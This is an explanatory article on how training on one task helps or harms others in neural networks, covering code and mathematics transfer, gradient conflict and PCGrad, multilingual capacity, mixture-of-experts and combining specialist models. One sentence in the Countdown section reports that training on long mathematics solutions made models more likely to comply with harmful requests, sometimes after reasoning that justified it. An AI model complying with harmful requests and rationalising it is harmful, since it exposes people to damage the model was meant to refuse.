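General language models are trained on a lot of computer code, and researchers have long suspected that this helps the models reason about other things. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains that code is more logically consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary language, and that it builds complicated structures from simple ones.

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tests than a text-only model of the same size. The model also beat a text-only model five times as large, although most of the tests had nothing to do with code. However, the text-only models came from an earlier project, so code may not have been the only difference.

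*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reviews other studies with mixed results. One found that training on code made models better at entity tracking, which means following what happens to each thing in a passage. Another compared existing models and found no benefit on tests based on cognitive psychology. A third found that removing code from the training data made the model worse at answering questions in several fields, but it didn't keep the total amount of data the same, so some of the loss may have come from training on less data.

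Training on code probably helps with some kinds of reasoning. But we can't tell from most of these comparisons whether it helps more than the same amount of additional text would, and we need to know that to call the benefit transfer from code in particular.

### Does mathematics carry over to other subjects?

Fine-tuning experiments are easier to control, because researchers can start from the same model each time. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward for correct answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later repeated the comparison with the same starting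 model and similar data.

| Test, score in % | Huan: before | Huan: imitation | Huan: reinforcement | Cheng: before | Cheng: imitation | Cheng: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
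| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |

Improving at a trained task is different from transferring to new ones, as the imitation results from Cheng and colleagues show. The model's score in competition mathematics more than quadrupled, but its programming score fell by over a third, so the mathematics score alone would be misleading evidence of better reasoning. The 2026 robot study found the opposite pattern, with joint training making robots slightly worse than single-task experts at the tasks they had practised but better with unfamiliar objects.

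Reinforcement learning carried over better in both studies, though less reliably in the second. Cheng and colleagues found that it made Qwen worse at following instructions and using software tools, while the same training raised the tool-use score of Google's Gemma 3 from 43.3% to 52.6%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms other abilities less than imitation does, but that the gains outside mathematics are limited.

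Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with mathematics. The two studies report very different planning scores for the same model before fine-tuning, 10.7% and 54.3%, so the way the researchers asked for answers or marked them must have mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning could have raised the score by teaching the model to give answers in a form the test accepted, without improving its planning. The gains in programming are more convincing because the two studies report similar scores for the model before fine-tuning.

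### Why imitation sometimes carries over

Later experiments show that imitation can also improve a model's performance in other subjects, so it is too simple to say that imitation teaches a model to copy and reinforcement learning teaches it to reason. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the imitation experiment with the same starting model. After one pass through the data, the model was again much better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its scores on other subjects had recovered and risen above their original level. Programming went from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

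The model's answers became extremely long early in training, then shortened as its scores recovered. Cheng and colleagues stopped training after one and a half passes, so they may have tested their model near its worst point. They also limited answers to 4,096 tokens on the tool-use test, where imitation cut Qwen's score from 30.9% to 4.1%, so some of that loss could come from answers that were cut off.

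The amount of data was also unequal. In a typical run, reinforcement learning produces eight attempts at every problem, while imitation uses a single solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the imitating model as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000. Imitation then carried over to other subjects about as well as reinforcement learning did. It did even better when 90% of the solutions came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model. This mix still requires reinforcement learning to produce most of the solutions.

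Training on the same number of examples doesn't always produce the same transfer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with imitation of correct proofs on a reasoning task, using the same number of training sequences for each. Reinforcement learning improved performance on other tests, but imitation didn't. One plausible reason is that ready-made proofs look very different from anything the model would write itself. Hou and colleagues found that solutions from a model similar to the one in training could be more useful than solutions from a stronger model.

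Cheng and colleagues offer a theory that fits much of this. A model has several strategies for solving problems, such as simplifying them or searching through every case. Imitation strengthens the strategies in the worked solutions, while reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that reaches the right answer. Either kind of training helps with a new subject if the strengthened strategies work there, and hurts if the subject needs a strategy the model has stopped using. Qwen did use fewer strategies per question after reinforcement learning, averaging 2.66 instead of 3.24.

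An experiment by Ren and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that ways of working can transfer separately from subject matter. They trained Qwen on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's score in competition mathematics rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and it also improved at programming and science. Training on real mathematics problems with short solutions, which left out the trial and error, raised the competition score only to 17.0%. The model had evidently learned habits from Countdown such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained almost nothing in mathematics from the same training. Training on long worked solutions to mathematics problems also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after producing reasoning that justified doing so.

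Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a smaller Qwen model in four subjects. Training on any of them raised its score on a standard mathematics test by about 20 percentage points, but its logic and puzzle scores barely improved unless it trained on logic or puzzles. Probably the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and practice at reasoning about almost anything made it better at using what it knew.

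## Negative transfer: how one task can damage another

Fine-tuning on mathematics made some language models worse at following instructions, and training one network on both phone-screen and robot-arm data lowered its score on robot tasks by 13 points. At least three things can cause such losses. The tasks may push the same weights in opposite directions, training on one task may produce behavior that is wrong for the other, or the network may be too small to learn both well. The cause matters because a larger network should help with a shortage of capacity but may do nothing about the wrong behavior.

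### When tasks pull the weights in opposite directions

A gradient has one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, so training moves the weights against the gradient. Suppose a network with two weights is learning tasks A and B, and the gradient is (1, 0) for A and (−2, 1) for B. Lowering the first weight slightly improves A but worsens B.

The simplest method adds the gradients, which gives (−1, 1), and steps against the sum. The first weight rises by a small amount $\eta$ and the second falls by $\eta$. A's loss changes by $1 \times \eta + 0 \times (-\eta) = +\eta$ and B's by $-2 \times \eta + 1 \times (-\eta) = -3\eta$, so the step improves B but makes A worse.

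Two gradients conflict when their inner product, the sum of the products of matching numbers, is negative. Here it is $1 \times (-2) + 0 \times 1 = -2$. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a correction called PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B = (1, 0) + \tfrac{2}{5}(-2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4),$$

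$$g_B' = g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A = (-2, 1) + 2\,(1, 0) = (0, 1).$$

The corrected gradients add up to (0.2, 1.4). A step against this sum lowers both losses, A's by 0.2$\eta$ and B's by 1.0$\eta$. PCGrad doesn't change gradients that don't conflict. With more than two tasks, it goes through the pairs in random order.

PCGrad's step lowers the two losses by only 1.2$\eta$ in total, compared with 2$\eta$ for a plain step of the same length. For small steps, following the plain sum of the gradients always reduces the total loss fastest, so conflict isn't harmful by itself. Yu and colleagues argue that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved. A gradient is accurate only near the current weights, so on a sharply curved surface, a step dominated by B can lower B's loss less than the gradients predict and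 raise A's loss more. They proved that PCGrad's step can then give a lower total loss than the plain one, and they reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning.

### Plain training usually does as well

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared simply summing the task losses with PCGrad and several similar methods. The tests covered pairs of handwritten digits, 40 attributes of faces, street scenes and Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. No method consistently beat simple summing. Earlier studies had often left out standard protections against overfitting, and one set of poor Meta-World results for summing probably came from not rescaling rewards.

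PCGrad is also slow, because it computes a separate gradient for every task. It was about 35 times slower than plain summing on the face data. On 50 robot tasks, it took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for plain training.

Kurin and colleagues suspect that PCGrad's benefits come partly from reducing overfitting. If two tasks' gradients were (1, 0) and (−2, 0), PCGrad would cancel both and training would stop, although a plain gradient step could still lower the total loss. Stopping early can prevent overfitting, but other methods do so with less computation. When the researchers removed those methods on the face data, plain training rapidly drove the training loss of all 40 tasks towards its minimum. The network could evidently learn all the tasks at once but had difficulty with new photographs.

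In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French in the training examples from 10% to 90%, which gave a curve of trade-offs between performance in the two languages. The results of PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods they tested fell on this curve, so choosing a suitable mix of examples could match any of them.

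Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. At that speed, Xin and colleagues could instead train a plain network with four times as many layers. Larger networks improved every trade-off, so enlarging the network was clearly a better use of extra computation.

Later studies also found no clear advantage for PCGrad. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained a small network to recognise objects in six kinds of picture, including photographs, paintings and sketches. Plain averaging reached 46.8% accuracy, PCGrad 42.8%, and a weighted average with tuned weights 48.0%. However, PCGrad was designed for several tasks on the same inputs, and on the face data all the methods were within a fraction of a point of one another. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via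 Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) also notes that methods of this kind can make performance worse.

Some ways of balancing tasks help. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), plain training succeeded 63.3% of the time on 50 Meta-World tasks and PCGrad 59.7%, with overlapping margins of error. FAMO, which adjusts the weight of each task during training, reached 74.5%. But a plain network with a separate output layer for each task did about as well, at 74.0%.

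PCGrad may have little to correct in large language models. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradients rarely conflict when these models train on many kinds of data, and mostly point in similar or unrelated directions.

### A habit that works in one task and fails in another

Training a network on one task alone can also harm its performance on others. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual puzzles and games and used them to train a text-and-image model by reinforcement learning. For the puzzles, they trained the model on one category at a time and tested it on two held-out environments from each of six categories. The table gives the model's original scores out of 100, then the change in points after each kind of training.

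| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original score) | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
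| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Most of the transfer was positive, but geometry transferred least. Training on geometry lowered the score in three other categories and cut the puzzle score almost in half. The answer to many geometry tasks is a single quantity, such as the area of a shape. Meng and colleagues think the model learned to read answers directly from the picture, which fails on tasks that need step-by-step work. Some of the smaller changes could easily be chance, since several of the original scores were close to zero.

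Meng and colleagues rank cognition tasks as the best source of transfer and attribute this to their variety, but their total includes the gain in the trained category itself. Without that gain, algorithmic tasks rank first and cognition falls to fifth of six. Excluding it puts cognition at a slight disadvantage, because scores on the cognition tests rose easily and those gains no longer count toward cognition's total. Geometry ranks last either way, so the evidence that narrow training transfers badly is stronger than the evidence that varied training transfers well.

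In a second experiment, the model trained on one game and then played four. Training on FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a frozen grid without falling into holes, caused the clearest damage. It raised the model's FrozenLake score from 0.3 to 97.7 and also helped with Minesweeper and the box-pushing game Sokoban. But it lowered the score in 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, from 0.2 to −2.5. This 2.7-point drop is nearly half the size of the 6-point gain from training on 2048 itself. Training on 2048, by contrast, raised the FrozenLake score by almost 26 points.

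Meng and colleagues suggest that FrozenLake teaches cautious, local moves, while every move in 2048 rearranges the whole board. Their explanation resembles Cheng and colleagues' theory that training strengthens some problem-solving strategies and weakens others. One could test this explanation by comparing the model's moves in 2048 before and after the FrozenLake training.

The other two explanations fit this case poorly. The model wasn't training on 2048, so there was no second gradient to conflict with FrozenLake's, and a game as small as FrozenLake is unlikely to use up a large model's capacity. Training on both games might well prevent the damage, because the model could then learn which habit suits which game.

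### Finding the damage inside a language model

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) traced interference to particular parts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. They trained it by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing.

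Conflict between whole gradients couldn't explain this. When the researchers trained a model on all four domains together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering had almost no overall tendency to agree or disagree. However, they consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and reinforced each other in others.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmony in Diversity* that large helpful and harmful effects between examples from different domains similarly added up to almost nothing. Suppressing all these effects also loses the helpful ones. Their method instead uses both kinds, and the resulting generalist beat single-domain training by about a point on average across ten benchmarks.

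Ding and colleagues next looked at which neurons (units of the network) each domain changed and which it used. Training on a single domain left 77% to 89% of the parameters almost unchanged. Different domains mostly changed different neurons, and less than a third of the 10% of neurons that changed most in one domain were also among the most changed in another. But mathematics and question answering shared about two-thirds of their most active neurons. Training on question answering could therefore disturb neurons that mathematics relied on, even if mathematics training had barely changed them. Creative writing shared fewer active neurons with mathematics, and training on it did less damage.

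To test this account, the researchers reset selected neurons to their earlier values after the question-answering stage. They chose neurons that both domains used, that question answering had changed a lot, and that the two domains had pushed in opposite directions. Resetting 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20% of the lost mathematics performance, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons recovered none. Resetting a larger selection of 9.8%, which included parts of the attention layers, recovered 57% and lowered question-answering performance by only 0.13 points.

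Before the question-answering stage, the mathematics loss also curved four to seven times as sharply along this selected change as along comparable random ones. This supports the PCGrad paper's idea that curvature worsens interference, although whole gradients don't show where the damage occurred here.

A short extra round of mathematics training worked even better, raising the final model's mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0 while changing the other three scores by less than 0.6 points. Since the same network could hold all four skills, a lack of capacity can't explain most of the loss. The repaired model averaged 66.4, compared with 65.6 for joint training on all four domains and 67.3 for four separate specialists. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may not mean much.

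### Too many languages for one network

Translation is the best-studied case of competition for capacity. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019), Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues at Google trained networks to translate between English and 102 other languages, and compared them with separate networks of similar size, each trained for one language and direction. The training data ranged from about 35,000 sentence pairs for the rarest languages to 2 billion for the most common. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

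| Direction | Training | 25 languages with most data | 52 in between | 25 with least data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | One network per language | 37.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
| Into English | All languages, into English only | 36.6 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Into English | All languages, both directions | 33.9 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| From English | One network per language | 29.3 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| From English | All languages, from English only | 28.8 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
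| From English | All languages, both directions | 28.0 | 16.9 | 12.8 |

Sharing a network helped the languages with little data and hurt those with a lot. The gain was far larger for translation into English, probably because all the data then helps the network learn to write English. Translation out of English requires a different output for each language.

The mix of training data also matters. When Arivazhagan and colleagues sampled sentences in proportion to the available data, the rarest languages scored only 6.2 in translation from English, about half the score of networks trained on each language separately. Sampling every language equally raised this to 12.9 but lowered the common languages from 28.6 to 27.2. The table shows results from a compromise between these two sampling methods. They also trained networks on 10, 25, 50 and 102 languages and tested them on the ten languages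 all four shared. Performance fell as the number of languages grew, mainly for languages with medium or large amounts of data.

Larger networks reduce negative transfer. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) describes results from 2019 in which deeper and wider models translated better for all languages. Depth helped most for languages with little data. The experiments in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) covered 15 languages and did not determine how much larger a network would have to be for many more.

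Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, provide an estimate for language models, based on 774 training experiments with up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each language with the formula

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens per language. $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. The fit gave $\phi = 0.11$, so each added language takes up some capacity. It also gave $\psi = -0.04$, so the languages help one another and each needs slightly less data.

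Covering four times as many languages without losing quality takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises 3.84-fold. Training four separate single-language models takes four times the computation of training one, so a shared model for all four languages saves only about 4%. It saves much more storage, since it has 1.4 times the parameters of a single specialist instead of four times. But each answer takes about 1.4 times as much computation as it would from a specialist, even for someone who needs only one language.

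These are averages, and English loses the most, because it gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Longpre and colleagues also estimated transfer between 38 languages and found that pairs with the same script showed noticeably better transfer than pairs with different scripts. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted the effect in the opposite direction.

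Results here also depend heavily on what researchers hold fixed. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) kept the amount of English text constant while adding up to 400 other languages, and English performance barely changed. The paper argues that the "curse of multilinguality", the usual name for the loss in performance from adding languages, is really a "curse of capacity", because a model can absorb only so much text, whatever the language.

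A theoretical result also suggests that adding languages needn't require much more capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) studies embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text. In principle, their capacity has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 takes the same extra capacity as going from 10 to 100. The paper still found a loss of quality in real models, which depended on the data, the computation and the evaluation method. The proof shows only that good representations can fit, and training may not find them. It also covers only how a network represents languages, while a model has to store vocabulary and facts as well.

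### When competition turns into benefit

Text, images and speech differ more than two languages do. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) compares a model trained on two kinds of data with two separate models, each trained on as much of its own kind as the joint model saw. If the joint model does worse, the two kinds of data are in competition. If it does better, there is synergy. In simplified form, the paper's law is

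$$L_{\text{joint}} = L_{\text{separate}} - C + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L_{\text{separate}}$ is the average loss of the separate models, $N$ is the model's size and $D$ is the amount of data. $C$ is the benefit of combining the two kinds of data, and the last two terms are the cost of competition, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Suppose $C$ is 0.05. In a small model, the competition terms might be 0.06 and 0.02, so joint training raises the loss by 0.03. In a larger model with more data, they might fall to 0.02 and 0.01, so joint training lowers the loss by 0.02. The paper calls the point where the competition terms add up to $C$ the "competition barrier". It fits the law to smaller models, predicts where the barrier lies for each pair, and compares the prediction with a training run on speech and text. The authors expect the synergy between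 those two to increase with further scaling.

The formula itself guarantees part of this optimistic picture. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the law treats synergy as a constant. The competition terms approach zero as the model and data grow, so any pair with a positive $C$ must eventually benefit. Measurements can support a predicted barrier near the tested sizes, but they are much weaker evidence about far larger models. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) offers a more flexible law that covers more than two kinds of data and allows one kind to help another without benefiting equally in return. It also accounts for repeated data, which matters when one kind is scarce.

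### Paying for breadth in storage

In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so adding parameters increases the computation needed for each answer. A mixture-of-experts network avoids much of this increase because some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

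Suppose a network has 200 million shared parameters and 64 experts of 100 million each, and the router picks two experts per token. The network stores 6.6 billion parameters but uses only 400 million for each token, so it needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary network with 400 million parameters. Its experts can store what it has learned about many tasks, and only a small part of that is used for any one token.

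The design can also reduce interference, because tasks that use different experts don't change each other's expert weights. The router learns which experts to use as the rest of the model trains, so nobody has to assign subjects to them. By contrast, Yang and colleagues decided in advance which layers phone and robot tasks would share, and Seto and colleagues trained a complete model for each domain. Another option is to train specialists separately and then combine them.

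Breadth still has drawbacks in this design. The computer has to keep all the experts in memory, even those it rarely uses, and tasks can still interfere in the shared layers and the router. A parameter used for only a few tokens also usually adds less to performance than one used for all of them. A mixture-of-experts model with 6.6 billion parameters should therefore beat an ordinary network of 400 million, but we shouldn't expect it to match an ordinary network of 6.6 billion. Whether it counts as an efficient generalist depends on whether we compare it with networks that use the same computation per answer or the same memory.

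### How to tell the causes apart

When a generalist does worse than specialists, an experimenter should first compare their losses on the training examples. If the generalist does as well there and falls behind only on new examples, the problem is overfitting, as in the face experiment by Kurin and colleagues. If it is already behind on the training examples, it may have had too little training on each task. Training it for longer, until it has had as much training on each task as that task's specialist, would test this. Testing the remaining explanations requires different changes, made one at a time.

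| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients | Only the way training combines the tasks' gradients | The generalist recovers at the same size and on the same data, and tuned task weights don't do as well |
| A misplaced habit | Name the task more clearly, or briefly retrain on the damaged one | The skill returns quickly and the other scores hold |
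| Too little capacity | The size of the generalist and of the specialists | The gap shrinks as both grow, with the data per task unchanged |

Counting conflicts between gradients isn't enough to predict whether joint training will hurt performance. Royer and colleagues found that conflicts often became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling steadily. Network size barely affected how often conflicts occurred. Yet with photographs and sketches, joint training went from worse than separate training to better as the networks grew, a change that capacity explains better than conflict does.

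Two tasks with similar gradients may still be a poor match for training together. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) grouped Meta-World tasks by their estimated effect on one another and achieved a 35% higher success rate than when it grouped them by gradient similarity.

The capacity test needs specialists at every model size, which Gato's experiments lacked. The test for a habit also has a weakness, because retraining could restore one skill by damaging others that nobody measured. The causes can also occur together. Two tasks may have to share neurons in a small network, whereas a larger one could give each task its own, so a shortage of capacity can itself produce local conflicts like those Ding and colleagues found. Repeating their neuron-resetting experiment on models of several sizes would show how often that happens.

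## Training specialists and combining them into one language model

Some language model developers now make several copies of one general model, train each copy on a different domain, such as mathematics or programming, and then combine the copies into a single model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes the usual goal as one model that is the same size as each specialist and has the abilities of all of them.

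Developers combine specialists to get a better generalist, but the method is also an unusually good way to measure how much breadth lowers performance. The specialists and the generalist have the same architecture, number of parameters and pre-training, so they differ only in the last stages of training. In most of the experiments so far, the generalist's average score is within about two points of the specialists', sometimes above and sometimes below.

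### How specialists teach the generalist

The main way to combine the copies is on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student network learns from text it has written itself. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version used by Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on a broad set of examples. The specialists and the student all start from this model.
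2. They train one copy on each domain, usually by reinforcement learning, and then freeze its weights.
3. The student gets a prompt from any of the domains and writes an answer.
4. The specialist for that domain reads the answer. At every position, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The last three steps repeat many times, and only the student goes into use. Its loss is the "reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence", a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's:

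$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_d(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the student's answer, which is $|y|$ tokens long. At position $t$, the tokens already written are $y_{<t}$, and $v$ ranges over every possible next token. The probability of $v$ is $\pi_\theta$ under the student and $\pi_d$ under the specialist for the prompt's domain, $d$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and answers.

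Suppose the student is solving $2x = 10$ and has written "x =". The student gives probabilities of 0.6 to "8", 0.3 to "5" and 0.1 to "2", while the mathematics specialist gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss at this position is 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1), or about 0.40. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.03.

The loss weights each term by the student's own probability for that token, so it is high when the student assigns a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the specialist. A good token adds little to the loss if the student gives it almost no probability. The method therefore works best when the two models already behave similarly, which is more likely if they started as the same model. Ma and colleagues found that this common origin was critical for stable training.

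Training the student on answers it writes itself solves an old problem with imitation. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, explains that a model trained only on text from people or other models never practises continuing from its own mistakes, although it has to do so in use. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, but it often gives one reward for a whole answer of, say, 2,000 tokens, whereas a specialist can give feedback on every token.

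Some developers save computation by scoring only the token the student wrote. In the example, that would make "8" less likely without showing that "5" is better. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches from the same starting model. After 50 updates, scoring only the written token raised the average by 0.5 points, while comparing many possible tokens raised it by 1.7 to 2.0. Comparing 16 tokens worked about as well as comparing the whole vocabulary.

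### Which models use it

DeepSeek (2026) reports that on-policy distillation completely replaced joint reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained a single student model to match more than ten specialist models. It compared the student's and specialists' probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because scoring single tokens often made training unstable.

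Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same general approach for a 309-billion-parameter model. By default, training also rewards the student for correct answers, so the specialists aren't the student's only source of improvement. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student trained with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Only one specialist scores each answer, so adding specialists doesn't increase the computation needed to score a batch.

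Chang and colleagues report that NVIDIA also used this method for several Nemotron models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, and that Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K3. The specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra came from separate training pipelines, so NVIDIA first gave the student a short round of ordinary fine-tuning.

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, seems to use on-policy distillation for a different purpose. Zhang's survey links it with keeping a model from losing skills between training stages, where the teacher can be an earlier version of the same model. Comparing a model with that kind of teacher would measure how much it has forgotten, not how much performance it loses by being a generalist, which requires a comparison with separately trained specialists.

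### Adding the specialists' weights together

Specialists with a common starting point can also be combined without further training, by arithmetic on their weights. This is called model merging. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta_k$ is specialist $k$, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0),$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets how much of each specialist's change to keep. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in the mathematics specialist and 0.48 in the programming specialist. Averaging the two specialists gives 0.52, and adding both changes in full gives 0.54. A method called TIES removes the smallest changes and, where specialists disagree about the direction, keeps only the dominant one. Here that would give 0.56.

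Plain averaging dilutes every specialist's changes, and it worked badly in two studies. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports average scores of 53.7 for plain averaging of five specialists, 61.0 for TIES and 61.6 for on-policy distillation. The small gap between the last two is surprising, since TIES needs no further training.

Merging can work partly because the specialists had made fairly compatible changes. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, reinforcement learning had noticeably changed about 30% of the weights. Any two specialists had changed many more of the same weights than chance would predict, and their changes tended to point in slightly similar directions. Still, a merger of the mathematics and programming specialists scored higher than the mathematics specialist on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition (80.3 compared with 77.7), but lower than the programming specialist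 on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test (60.4 compared with 65.0).

### Five domains, separately and together

*To Mix or To Merge*, from February 2026, gives one of the most direct comparisons between combining specialists and training one model on all their domains. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 14 million varied examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of that model, producing five specialists, each trained on one domain, and a single model trained on all five. They distilled the five specialists into another copy of the fine-tuned model.

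| Test | Specialist for that domain | Joint training | Distilled from the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
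| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 (using software tools) | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| Average | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 |

Both generalists scored higher on average than the specialists, by 1.0 points with joint training and 1.4 with distillation. The clearest exception for joint training was programming, where the generalist scored about two points below the specialist on both tests. The science specialist was also a weak baseline on GPQA-Diamond, because the mathematics specialist scored higher, at 58.5. Both generalists scored more than three points below the mathematics specialist on that test.

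The joint model trained less on each domain than the specialists did. It trained for 1,000 steps across all five domains, while each specialist trained for 400 steps on its own domain. Tool-use problems made up 12% of the joint data, or about 120 steps if problems were sampled in proportion to dataset size. The joint model still beat the tool-use specialist. Training on the other four domains alone did not improve tool use, so they seem to help only when a model is also trained on tool use.

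Joint training took 10,051 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Training the five specialists took 15,779 and distilling them took another 1,452, so joint training used 58.3% as many GPU-hours as training and distilling the specialists. When each specialist trained for only 200 steps, so that both methods used the same total number of reinforcement-learning steps, the merged model averaged 57.0 and the joint model averaged 61.2.

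This is strong evidence that joint training is efficient for someone who needs all five domains. Someone who only needs mathematics could train the specialist in 4,782 GPU-hours, less than half the joint model's total. No specialist in the study had the joint model's full budget, so we don't know whether the joint model would still do better at mathematics than a specialist trained with the same total computation.

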